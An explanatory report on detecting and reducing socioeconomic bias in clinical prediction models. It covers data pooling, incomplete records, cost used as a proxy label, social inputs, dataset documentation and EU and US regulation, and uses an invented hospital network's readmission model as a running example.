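Pooling has worked better with more patients. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto to predict death in hospital within two weeks. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both kinds of hospital. The gain was fairly consistent at the academic hospitals, but at the community hospitals the variation was as large as the gain itself. Community hospitals are not safety-net hospitals, and the study did not record SES. Its clearest lesson for the network is that two dissimilar groups of patients can each improve predictions for the other if both are large.

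Pooling data can obscure what happens at a small site. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) studied an extended version of the LACE readmission score at an urban academic hospital and two mostly rural hospitals in Tennessee. They recalibrated the score without retraining it, adjusting its probabilities to match how often patients were actually readmitted. Under statistical guidelines, the two mostly rural hospitals needed about 16,500 and 15,300 patients for this, but they had 3,187 and 905.

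When the researchers pooled the three sites, the urban hospital supplied between 88% and 97% of the records. Pooling gave almost the same result as using the urban hospital's adjustment everywhere, and it did not help the rural patients. Repeating each site's own records until the site had the required number worked at the larger rural site but not at the smaller one, where the adjustment probably overfitted to the 905 patients.

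The larger rural site had to expand its records about fivefold and the smaller one about seventeenfold. By comparison, balancing the Mayo cohort by HOUSES expanded the low-SES group less than fourfold, while balancing by the national ADI expanded it more than twentyfold. The two tasks differ, so the rural ratios don't set an exact limit for the Mayo study, but they give reason to distrust its national ADI results most.

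In a separate simulation with intensive-care records, Brown and colleagues found that generating synthetic patients with neural networks was the most effective way to improve calibration at small hospitals. This is somewhat more encouraging than the general case against synthetic records would suggest. Recalibration of this kind estimates only a slope and an intercept, so synthetic patients may be good enough for it even if they teach a model nothing new about how illness develops in poor patients.

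### Choosing which hospital to add

Tan and colleagues found that the effect of adding a hospital was related to what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between how often a model predicts an outcome in a group and how often the outcome occurs. Neither the share nor the number of a group's patients predicted the effect. The invented network's model flags 30% of low-SES patients, and 25% return, so at least 5% of its predictions for them must be wrong. Adding a hospital whose records bring the two rates closer together raises the maximum accuracy the model could reach for these patients.

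Across the US hospitals studied, adding data sources that reduced a group's mean discrepancy tended to improve accuracy for that group. Adding data from the best hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points on average, while adding data from the worst lowered it by 4.1. Choosing a good source generally helped more than recalibrating a model trained with a poor one, and doing both usually worked best.

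The network could make only limited use of this. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, since a large discrepancy forces errors. The best and worst sources were identified from results on the test patients, whereas a hospital would have to choose a source using one set of patients and check the choice on another. The study grouped patients by race, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with SES. In a second dataset, adding emergency admissions to a model for urgent ones cut accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but that dataset had only 17 urgent admissions of Black patients, so the drop may be mostly chance.

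### Images and insurance type

No imaging trial seems to have balanced training data by socioeconomic status alone. The closest is the AEquity study, in which choosing different X-rays lowered the false negative rate for Black patients on Medicaid by about 10 percentage points. That result combines the effects of race, insurance and data selection, so the contribution of insurance is unknown.

Many image collections cannot be balanced by socioeconomic status because they do not record it. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examines models that recognise rare findings on chest X-rays, including one trained to weight errors by the number of training images for each combination of finding and patient group. It can compare groups by insurance type in a large Boston collection, but not in VinDr-CXR, the second collection, which records only age and sex. Even the Boston test set of 78,946 images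 has between 48 and 454 positive cases for each rare finding, so dividing the rarest among several insurance types would leave a handful of cases per group, the same weakness as in the dementia study.

### What the trials jointly support

The trials changed their training data in different ways, which helps explain their different results. Liu and colleagues created synthetic records from the low-SES patients they already had, which gave those patients more weight in training. Error gaps narrowed, often with a small loss of overall accuracy, as one would expect when some patients gain weight relative to others. Fletcher and colleagues replaced some patients with others while keeping the cohort the same size, and accuracy barely changed. Subasri and colleagues added large numbers of real patients, and accuracy rose in both kinds of hospital. Norgeot and colleagues added a small number and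 saw no effect.

Together, these studies suggest that a group's share of the training data matters less than how many informative records the model has to learn from, including records of similar patients in other groups. This agrees with Rolf and colleagues' formula, in which a group's error depends on both the group's sample size and the total sample size, and with Alloula and colleagues' finding that changing group shares has little effect when a model represents the groups similarly. The evidence is indirect because only the Mayo and Pune studies varied the training mix by SES, and both had very few low-SES test patients.

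None of these trials tested recruiting more low-SES patients from the population the model serves, which is what the network is considering. The network could test this by training one model on its present cohort, a second on that cohort plus synthetic low-SES records, and a third on that cohort plus 1,733 newly recruited low-SES patients, which would raise the low-SES share to 25%. It would then compare the three models' predictions for the same test patients. If the second model did as well as the third, recruitment would not be worth its cost for the network's model.

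The present test set is too small to measure the expected benefit of recruitment reliably. The learning curves predict that recruitment would lower the low-SES error rate from 30.0% to 27.3%. Among the 400 low-SES test patients, that means roughly 11 more correct predictions, with about three more readmissions caught and about eight fewer false alarms. Retraining a model also changes some predictions at random. If it changed 40, the net effect would typically be about six predictions in either direction, which could hide or mimic much of the improvement. With 1,600 low-SES test patients and the same rate of random changes, the expected improvement would be about 43 predictions and the random effect about 13.

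The network should also repeat the training on several random draws, as Fletcher and colleagues did. It should test on patients from a later year, which the Mayo study did not do. It should report the gap by insurance type and by an area score as well as by the measure it used for balancing, and separately for men and women. In the Mayo data, the gap always narrowed on the balancing measure but sometimes widened on another.

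## What a representative cohort does not repair

If the invented network recruited its 1,733 extra patients, low-SES patients would make up 25% of the training cohort, matching the target population. According to the learning curves, the balanced error rate would still be 27.3% for low-SES patients and 20.0% for the others. The difference between the two groups' error floors, which more patients of the same kind would not change, accounts for 5.3 points of that 7.3-point gap.

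Missing records and absent variables can both raise the lowest error rate a model can reach for a group. Wrong labels can be worse, because they can make measured error rates lower than the true ones. Data from more patients at the same hospitals will usually have the same faults.

### Missing records in the childhood asthma study

Juhn's team at Mayo Clinic trained two models to predict asthma attacks, using data from 133 children at one Mayo Clinic practice, and tested them on 113 others. Both models had higher error rates for the poorest children. The team then checked how complete those children's records were.

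The models started with 29 possible inputs from the previous three years of records. The Naïve Bayes model kept only five: earlier attacks, symptoms, hospital visits for asthma, rescue medicine and controller medicine. The gradient boosting model used more, including race and the child's HOUSES quarter.

Most of the extra error for the poorest children came from attacks that the models failed to predict:

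| | Lowest HOUSES quarter | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, Naïve Bayes | 5 of 8 | 12 of 29 |
| Attacks missed, gradient boosting | 4 of 8 | 7 of 29 |
| False alarms, Naïve Bayes | 3 of 7 | 23 of 63 |
| False alarms, gradient boosting | 4 of 7 | 39 of 63 |

The researchers then counted how often seven entries that matter in asthma care were missing. These are the shares for the training and test children together:

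| Missing entry | Lowest HOUSES quarter (37 children) | Other children (194) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to smoking | 65% | 38% |
| Days of school missed | 62% | 39% |
| Whether the family followed the treatment plan | 62% | 45% |
| Advice under national guidelines | 57% | 41% |
| Severity of the asthma | 46% | 24% |
| Type of asthma | 97% | 90% |
| Routine check-up | 14% | 12% |

Every entry was missing more often for the poorest children. One likely reason is that they had less contact with the clinic between visits. In unpublished figures from the same team, 68% of families in the lowest HOUSES quarter had access to the clinic's online portal, compared with 92% in the highest. At the end of a clinical trial, the clinic had an asthma control score for 99% of children whose families used the portal and 77% of the rest.

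Juhn's team also looked for children who met the criteria for asthma but had no diagnosis code for it. They found this in 12% of the poorest children in the training data, compared with 9.8% of the others. The difference was similar in the test data (8.1% against 6.6%).

### How much the asthma study proves

The evidence that poorer children had less complete records is stronger than the evidence that the models performed worse for them. The differences in records of smoking, school absence and severity are larger than chance would easily produce, but the error rates for the poorest group are based on only 15 test children. The difference in undiagnosed asthma is negligible. It affected 7 of 71 poor children across both cohorts, and an equal rate would have given about six.

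The researchers' own table doesn't support their claim that the gap by SES was larger than the gaps by age, sex and race. With Naïve Bayes, the balanced error rate for boys was 1.75 times the rate for girls, while the ratio for SES was 1.35. With gradient boosting, the ratios for age (1.57) and race (1.48) were both larger than the ratio for SES (1.25).

Razzano attributes the higher error rate partly to the incomplete records, which is plausible, but nobody tested it. None of the Naïve Bayes model's five inputs is among the seven entries listed as missing, so a blank for smoking or severity could not have misled that model directly. The blanks may instead be a sign that the whole record was sparse, including the entries on symptoms and medicines that the model did use. To test this, the researchers would have had to fill in the blanks and rerun the models.

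Research on health records often shows a difference between groups without evidence that bias caused it. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of bias in these records and excluded 45 at the last stage for this reason.

The study covered only Olmsted County, where two health systems provide nearly all the care and about 98% of residents let researchers use their records. In a large city, where a poor family might use several clinics and emergency departments that don't share records, the difference in completeness between poorer and richer patients' records could well be larger.

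### How to find and repair missing records

The simplest check is to count blank entries in each group, as Juhn's team did. Visits to other hospitals leave no blank entries, so to find them the network needs a second source, such as insurance claims, for at least a sample of patients.

It can also split its low-SES test patients by how complete their histories are. If the model performs about as well for those with full histories as it does for higher-SES patients, missing records are a likely cause of the gap. If it performs badly for both low-SES groups, the cause is probably something else. The comparison is imperfect because people with full histories are often sicker, which Perets and colleagues call "informative presence bias".

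Recruiting more patients does not fill the gaps in their records. If half of a typical low-SES patient's earlier admissions happened elsewhere, the records of the next 1,733 recruits will have the same gap, and the model will only become more precise at predicting from incomplete histories.

Finding the missing part of patients' records helps. *Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Predicting Risk of Outcomes* (Bhavsar, Gao and colleagues, 2018), for example, combined records from Duke University's health system with those of a community health centre that mainly treats underserved patients in the same county. Duke's system provides primary care to an estimated 85% of residents of that county, Durham County, North Carolina. Unlike a hospital somewhere else, the health centre serves the same population, so its records can fill gaps in the same people's histories.

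Suppose the network links its records to those of nearby hospitals, and that this lowers the low-SES floor from 22.5% to 19.5%. The learning curves then give these results, if the link makes no difference to higher-SES patients:

| | Low-SES error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit 1,733 low-SES patients | 27.3% | 7.3 points |
| Link the records of the present cohort | 27.0% | 7.0 points |
| Do both | 24.3% | 4.3 points |

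A modest improvement in the records would be worth about as much as more than doubling the number of low-SES patients.

The linked records must also be available when the model is in use. If claims arrive six months late, the network can use them to complete its training data, but the model will still have only a partial history for a patient discharged today. It might even perform worse than before, because it was trained on full histories and now has to score partial ones.

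Some gaps are easier to repair. Staff can ask about smoking or missed school by telephone instead of waiting for the family to log in to a portal. Software that reads clinical notes can recover diagnoses that nobody coded, as it did for many of the children with asthma. Developers can also stop treating a blank as a "no". Bhavsar and colleagues assumed that a patient with no diagnosis code for diabetes did not have diabetes. This common assumption is often reasonable, but it fails most often for people who rarely see a doctor. For laboratory tests, they used the number of times a patient had each test. This avoids guessing at missing results, but the counts also depend on access to care, so the model's predictions may reflect access rather than health.

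### A wrong label in millions of records

The best-known labelling fault in health care is using cost as a stand-in for illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, companies applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

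The product used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict their total medical costs the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their primary care doctor, who decided whether to enrol them.

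The data included the scores, the inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, more severe kidney failure and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The score predicted costs accurately for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted costs correctly necessarily underestimated their illness.

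All of the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the lower spending on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic, take time off work or find child care, and Black patients are more often poor. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or a justified lack of trust in doctors. If poverty accounts for much of the difference, a cost label would also understate the illness of poor White patients, though the study didn't test this.

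A better mix of patients could not have solved the problem, because the added patients' costs accurately reflected unequal care. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data, with almost 3.7 million insured patients, the bias remained.

### What changing the label achieved

The study's most quoted figure is that fixing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This came from a simulation that replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's actual number of chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict, which no model could know in advance. The result therefore shows how much illness the score missed, but not what a corrected model would achieve.

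To find that out, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, on two-thirds of the data. They then looked at the top 3% of scores among the remaining patients:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
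| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 26.7%. The patients selected by the new model accounted for less of the spending and more of the illness, which is appropriate for a programme meant for sick patients. This increase is a better guide than the simulation to what relabelling can do.

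Review by doctors made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. A hospital that relies on staff to catch a model's mistakes should therefore check how often they catch them.

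Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a correction. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process and replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. Before the change, Black patients in the manufacturer's data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Afterwards they had 7,758 more, a reduction of 84%.

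This repair took fewer resources than recruitment because it needed no new patients and no new type of model. It did require people who understood the illnesses and the records well enough to build a better label, and the researchers had laboratory results and diagnoses that many insurers lack. The new label counts a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so patients who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are. The cost label had the same fault to a greater degree.

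### Is a wrong label data bias or algorithm bias?

The study supports classing a poorly chosen label as either algorithm bias or data bias. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in developing a prediction algorithm, which makes a poor choice sound like a design fault. But they also write that developers need to change only the data they feed the model, not how they fit it. Perets and colleagues list poor labelling among the data-related biases, yet they call the result of using costs as the label "machine bias".

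Data bias is the better category for this case because a label is part of the training data and the successful repair changed only the label. The manufacturer was still responsible for choosing the original label. The case is also the best support for the claim that data bias is easier to fix, although it supports the claim only for labels. The repair required no additional patients, and AEquity later selected the same replacement label from a small sample.

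A developer can detect such a fault by comparing patients from different groups who have the same score, using a measure of health that the model didn't learn from. Comparing error rates on the label itself won't reveal it, because the model predicted costs accurately. The network could compare the blood tests of low-SES and higher-SES patients with similar readmission scores, or their deaths in the following months. If the low-SES patients are consistently sicker, the label is probably missing some of their returns to hospital.

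### Choosing patients by SES and giving SES to the model

So far the network has used SES to decide whom to recruit and to compare error rates. SES is not an input to the model, so two patients with identical clinical records get the same score, even if one is returning to a house and the other to a car.

The network could also make SES an input, alongside age and diagnoses, so that the model could give those two patients different scores. Recruiting low-SES patients helps the model learn the patterns in their records, but it can't reveal a difference between the two patients that their records don't contain. Chen and colleagues would call the resulting error noise, which only a new variable can reduce.

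Whether a model should include a social input also depends on how its score is used. Patients with higher readmission scores get more help, so an input that raises poor patients' scores would direct help to them. But in a model that ranked kidney transplant candidates by how long the organ would last, the same kind of input could move poor patients down the list, because recipients with low HOUSES scores have lost their transplanted kidneys more often.

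### Trials of social inputs

Four studies that added neighbourhood measures to clinical records give rather different impressions of how much they help.

Bhavsar and colleagues gave their model 41 clinical and demographic inputs, trained it on 90,097 adults and tested it on 122,812 from a later period. They then added a score for the deprivation of each patient's census tract. People in poorer areas went to the emergency department sooner and had earlier hospital stays for asthma, heart attacks and strokes, so the score was clearly related to health. But it hardly changed the C statistic, which is similar to the AUROC:

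| Outcome | Neighbourhood only | Records only | Gain from adding neighbourhood to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.606 | 0.747 | +0.008 |
| Emergency visit | 0.629 | 0.746 | +0.006 |
| Asthma | 0.608 | 0.752 | +0.004 |
| Outpatient visit | 0.507 | 0.674 | +0.003 |
| Influenza | 0.503 | 0.562 | +0.003 |
| Hospital stay | 0.532 | 0.740 | +0.002 |
| Stroke | 0.500 | 0.854 | +0.001 |
| Heart attack | 0.525 | 0.892 | None |

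The study's explanation is that the records already contained much of the information in the neighbourhood score. But age, sex, race and insurance type together accounted for 28.7% of the variation in that score, so this can be only part of the reason. Another reason is probably that the county has just 73 census tracts, and the score treats everyone in a tract alike. The study also measured accuracy for all patients together, so an input that helped a small group could leave the average almost unchanged.

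Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, did examine smaller groups. They used 54,380 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and linked each patient's ZIP code to social data for the county, rather than a smaller area, to protect patients' identities. They used three types of model to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and death within a year.

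Adding the social data did not improve the AUROC for any of the three outcomes. The researchers repeated the readmission test on 13,324 patients from the All of Us programme, who came from many hospitals across the country. The AUROC was 0.60 with and without the social inputs.

Some other measures did improve. Adding county health rankings to the model for deaths in hospital lowered its false positive rate from 9% to 4% and brought its predicted probabilities closer to the true frequencies. However, the model also caught fewer of the patients who died. The researchers flagged every patient whose predicted risk was above 50%, and the models ranked patients no better than before, so raising the threshold alone would probably have reduced false alarms about as much.

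The researchers report that social inputs can help particular groups, but their evidence of a benefit is weak. They tested five groups of patients with diabetes. Of 405 comparisons, 19 were significantly better with the social inputs and 14 were significantly worse, while chance alone would make about 20 look significant. For Black patients, seven comparisons were better and seven were worse.

The same data were more useful for checking the model than for improving it. The readmission model raised more false alarms for patients from areas with low incomes, low levels of schooling and many commuters on public transport. An audit by age, sex and race would not have shown these differences.

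The most favourable results come from heart failure. Researchers at Northwestern University used a registry of 210,368 heart-failure patients to predict who would die in hospital or have a long stay. Their best model missed more high-risk patients among women, Black patients and people with low SES. When they added 15 social measures for the patients' areas, including the ADI and the SDI, the differences between groups shrank without a loss of overall accuracy. The senior author, Yuan Luo, explains in HealthITAnalytics' *Using Social Determinants of Health Data in Machine Learning Reduced Bias* that the measures make the models "explicitly aware" of social conditions, so they can learn to correct for them.

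A second team used the same registry to predict deaths and found that ZIP-code measures improved the predictions for Black patients but not for others. This would explain why studies that report only average accuracy see no benefit. It doesn't explain the mixed results for Black patients in Boston, although county data may be too coarse to show an effect. The Northwestern result calls for caution because a long stay is partly a social outcome. A patient may stay longer because there is nobody at home to provide care, in which case social measures would predict the stay well but be a poor guide to how ill the patient was.

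Social data about individuals might work better than data about areas. Yang, Kwak and colleagues note that studies with personal social data generally report better predictions, often for specific outcomes such as HIV or suicide attempts. But few hospitals have such data, and fewer than 15% of All of Us participants had completed the programme's social survey. Inferring social needs from records isn't a reliable substitute. Razzano describes a study by Gregory and colleagues in which a model with 78 inputs identified social needs less well for non-White and Hispanic patients than for White patients. Using its output in another model would carry those errors over.

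An accurate household measure does not guarantee fair predictions either. The gradient boosting model in the asthma study had each child's HOUSES quarter as an input, and it still missed half of the attacks among the poorest children. Its training data included only 22 such children, so it had little chance to learn how HOUSES quarter related to their risk of an attack.

### When a model learns to expect less care

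Adding a social variable can make predictions worse if the label is faulty. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) studied models trained to predict a proxy for the true outcome. They show that developers should leave out a variable if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions.

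One example is a model that predicts arrests to estimate crime. Police patrol some areas more heavily, so people there have longer arrest records for the same behaviour. Adding area as an input can then improve the model's predictions of arrests while making its predictions of crime worse.

Medicine has a close parallel. Suppose two patients each saw a doctor four times last year, and one of them is poor and lives far from the clinic. Four visits took more effort for the poor patient, who is therefore probably the sicker of the two. But because visits take more effort, the poor patient may also make fewer of them next year. A model that predicts visits or costs would learn to give a lower score to the patient who needs more care. The Durham data contain a hint of this. People in poorer areas had earlier emergency visits and hospital stays, but people in richer areas returned sooner for outpatient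 appointments.

The invented network runs the same risk, because it does not record returns to other hospitals. Suppose 1,000 low-SES and 1,000 higher-SES patients have identical clinical records:

| | Low-SES | Higher-SES |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who return to any hospital | 30% | 25% |
| Share of those returns that go to another hospital | 40% | 8% |
| Returns that the network records | 18% | 23% |
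| Predicted risk without SES as an input | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Predicted risk with SES as an input | 18% | 23% |

If nurses call everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, they will call both groups when using the model without SES. With the model that includes SES, they will call all of the higher-SES patients and none of the low-SES patients, who need the call more. The model with SES would still look more accurate on the network's own test data.

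Leaving SES out avoids that harm, but the model still underestimates risk for both groups, especially for low-SES patients. Leaving a variable out also doesn't always work. The health-cost product did not use race, but it still predicted the lower spending on Black patients from its other inputs.

A commentary by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, suggests that developers think this through beforehand by drawing a diagram of what causes what, including things they can't observe, such as access to care. The diagram shows whether poverty changes a patient's health, the record of it, or both. Data alone can't confirm that the diagram is right, so developers need advice from people who know how the records came about.

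The network also needs the true outcome for some of its patients, because the rule depends on how SES relates to that outcome. Claims data for a sample of discharges would provide these outcomes. If the sample showed that low-SES patients often return to other hospitals, the network should correct the label before it tries SES as an input. With corrected labels, the model in the example would estimate the risk at 30% for the low-SES patients and 25% for the others, and the nurses would call both groups.

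## Documenting the cohort and deciding whether the model may be used

Before the network uses its readmission model, people who did not build it should be able to judge it from its documentation. They may sit on a hospital committee, work for a regulator or buy software for another hospital. They need to know whom the model is for, who was in the training cohort, how often the model is wrong for each group, and what the developers still don't know.

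### What a reviewer should find

The most detailed guidance comes from STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations, 18 for people who compile datasets and 11 for people who use them to build or test AI. The project began with race and ethnicity but later widened, and its examples of relevant characteristics now include SES.

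For a model like the network's, a reviewer should look for these items:

- the groups in the dataset, the reasons for defining them that way, and any group that the developers know is absent
- the source of each characteristic (the patient, a member of staff or a computer) and the share of entries marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say"
- the amount of missing data in each group, with the likely causes
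- the origin of the labels, especially any that stand in for something else, as health costs stood in for health needs
- error rates with confidence intervals for groups that the developers named in advance, and a search for problems in other groups
- any method that changes the model's performance for some groups, such as separate thresholds
- the clinical risks that follow from all this, and a plan to monitor and reduce them

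The recommendations set no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum group size or a maximum error gap, because Alderman and colleagues want a written reflection on each item instead of a yes or no, and they treat an admitted shortcoming as a strength. This makes the guidance usable in any country, but it also means a hospital could follow every item and still release a model that serves poor patients badly, as long as it admitted the problem and had a plan to address it.

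The recommendations are based on expert agreement. The first round of voting had 194 participants, and the third had 71. No item was dropped in those rounds, and Alderman and colleagues concede that some participants may have accepted items without much thought. Nobody seems to have tested whether models documented this way are fairer.

*Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias* (Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, 2023) reports the conclusions of an expert panel convened by two US health agencies. The panel's five principles are to promote equity, to be transparent, to involve patients and communities, to be open about trade-offs, and to hold someone accountable for the results. Before training a model, the panel says, developers should check whether the data represent the intended patients, and document and correct any problems. After release, health systems should routinely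 compare outcomes between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, including people with lower incomes.

Chin and colleagues also define an unbiased algorithm as one for which patients with the same score have the same basic needs. This test differs from equal error rates, as the health-cost product showed, so a record should cover both.

Few clinicians will read answers to 29 recommendations. *A proposal for developing a platform that evaluates algorithmic equity and accuracy* (Cerrato, Halamka and Pencina, 2022) suggested a short label modelled on the ingredient list on food. The proposal was partly a response to a study of 130 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The published summaries for 59 of the devices gave no sample size for the test, and only 17 of the 130 discussed any demographic subgroup.

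Cerrato and colleagues give a sample label for RadiologyIntel, a fictitious abdominal scan reader. It lists the data sources, the type of model, and the hospitals and years that supplied the training patients. They write that developers should also break down the patients by socioeconomic status and geography, but the sample does so only by ethnicity and sex. It gives one accuracy figure (75%) for everyone, so a buyer could learn that 13% of the patients were Black, but not whether the software worked for them. The sample is only a starting point, and its gaps are easy to fill.

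### The network's record

Suppose the network defined low SES by the HOUSES index. A short record could look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict unplanned readmission, so that nurses can telephone high-risk patients after discharge |
| Target population | Adults discharged alive from any network hospital in the two years after launch, except to a hospice |
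| Social measure | HOUSES, lowest quarter of homes in the county, using the address at discharge |
| No HOUSES score | 540 training patients (5.4%), so far counted as higher-SES |
| Low-SES patients | 1,200 of 10,000 in training (12%), 400 of 1,600 in testing (25%), 25% of the target population |
| Low-SES rural patients | 200 in training (2%), 10% of the target population |
| Missed readmissions | Low-SES 40% (30–50%), higher-SES 25% (19–31%) |
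| False alarms | Low-SES 20% (15–25%), higher-SES 15% (13–17%) |
| Balanced error rate | Low-SES 30% (25–35%), higher-SES 20% (17–23%) |
| Label | Return to a network hospital; returns to other hospitals count as "not readmitted" |
| Known gaps | Visits to other hospitals are missing; about half of the error gap would remain after recruitment |
| Not yet checked | Health of low-SES and higher-SES patients with the same score; error rate for patients without a HOUSES score |
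| Plan | Obtain insurance claims for a sample of discharges, recruit 1,733 low-SES patients, retest on a later year |
| Responsible person and review date | A named clinician, six months after launch |

The entry on missing scores discloses a fault. HOUSES has no score for people in shelters, so the "higher-SES" group probably includes some of the network's poorest patients, and the true gap may be wider than 10 points. A reviewer could not learn this from the error rates alone.

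Low-SES rural patients would make up about 160 of the 1,600 test patients, and about 40 of them would be readmitted. With so few readmissions, the network could estimate the group's rate of missed readmissions only to within about 15 percentage points either way. It should still report that rate with its interval instead of leaving the row out.

### European Union law

Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest among these laws to requiring a representative cohort. It requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them. The article sets no numerical standard, so a cohort that is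 12% low-SES for a population that is 25% low-SES would not automatically break the law, but the network would have to explain why it was good enough.

A clinical model is usually high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Systems that prioritise emergency patients are high-risk even if they do not meet that condition. A hospital that builds such a model and uses it under its own name takes on the developer's duties.

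These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the high-risk deadlines to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

SES is not a protected ground in Article 10, which refers only to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. The EU's equality directives do not cover income. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on social origin or property, but neither term clearly covers poverty.

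Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability, including vulnerability due to "a specific social or economic situation", to distort their behaviour and so cause significant harm (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A readmission model that misses poor patients does not exploit them in this way.

The amendment also added Article 4a, on using sensitive data such as race to find and correct bias. Developers of high-risk systems may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article gives similar permission to hospitals that only use a high-risk system and to the makers and users of other AI, but does not require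 them to look for bias.

Income and housing are not among the sensitive categories in EU privacy law, so the network would not need Article 4a to use them. In this respect, an audit by SES is legally easier than an audit by race. But medical records are sensitive data, and the network would need a separate legal basis for training on them.

### United States law

US law has no general equivalent of Article 10. In 2021 the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators published principles for machine learning in medical devices, including that datasets should represent the intended patients. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices describe their data and report performance by subgroup. FDA guidance is not binding even in final form, so neither document creates a legal duty to measure errors by SES. The FDA might not review a readmission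 model at all, because a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions if the clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

Two rules of the US Department of Health and Human Services are more direct. The first, issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every hospital. Since May 2025, these programmes have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule does not include income among these inputs. In October 2025 a federal court set aside the rule's provisions on gender identity but did not change the duty on decision-support tools.

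Socioeconomic status could still matter indirectly, since a model that fails poor patients may also fail more Black or Hispanic patients. But an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal effects without proof of intent.

The second rule covers companies that sell certified health record systems. Since January 2025 they have had to give customers information about the predictive tools they supply, including who was in the training data and how well the data represented patients on characteristics such as social determinants of health. This is the only one of the US rules to mention social determinants. It does not apply to a model the network builds for itself. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so a hospital should check whether the repeal is final before relying on vendors for this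 information.

Ethical guidance goes further than US and European law. The World Health Organization's principle on equity in AI, quoted in *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, lists income along with age, sex and race.

### Linking addresses to housing and census data

Property tax records and census tables are mostly public. The legal difficulty arises when a hospital joins them to a patient's file, because this requires using the patient's address.

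In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main federal law on medical privacy, treats a street address in a patient's record as protected information. A hospital may generally use the address without the patient's permission to improve the quality of its own care. Using it for research meant to produce general knowledge requires the patient's permission or a waiver from a review board. If the network sends addresses to an outside company to obtain HOUSES scores, it also needs a contract requiring the company to protect them.

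Sharing the finished cohort is harder. The rule's checklist for de-identified data requires removing every geographic unit smaller than a state, including census tract and block-group codes. The only exception is the first three digits of a ZIP code, which can stay if more than 20,000 people live in that area. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. An expert may accept a broad category, such as "lowest quarter", more readily than a code for a block of 600 people. Alderman and colleagues similarly suggest publishing totals for each group where individual entries could expose someone.

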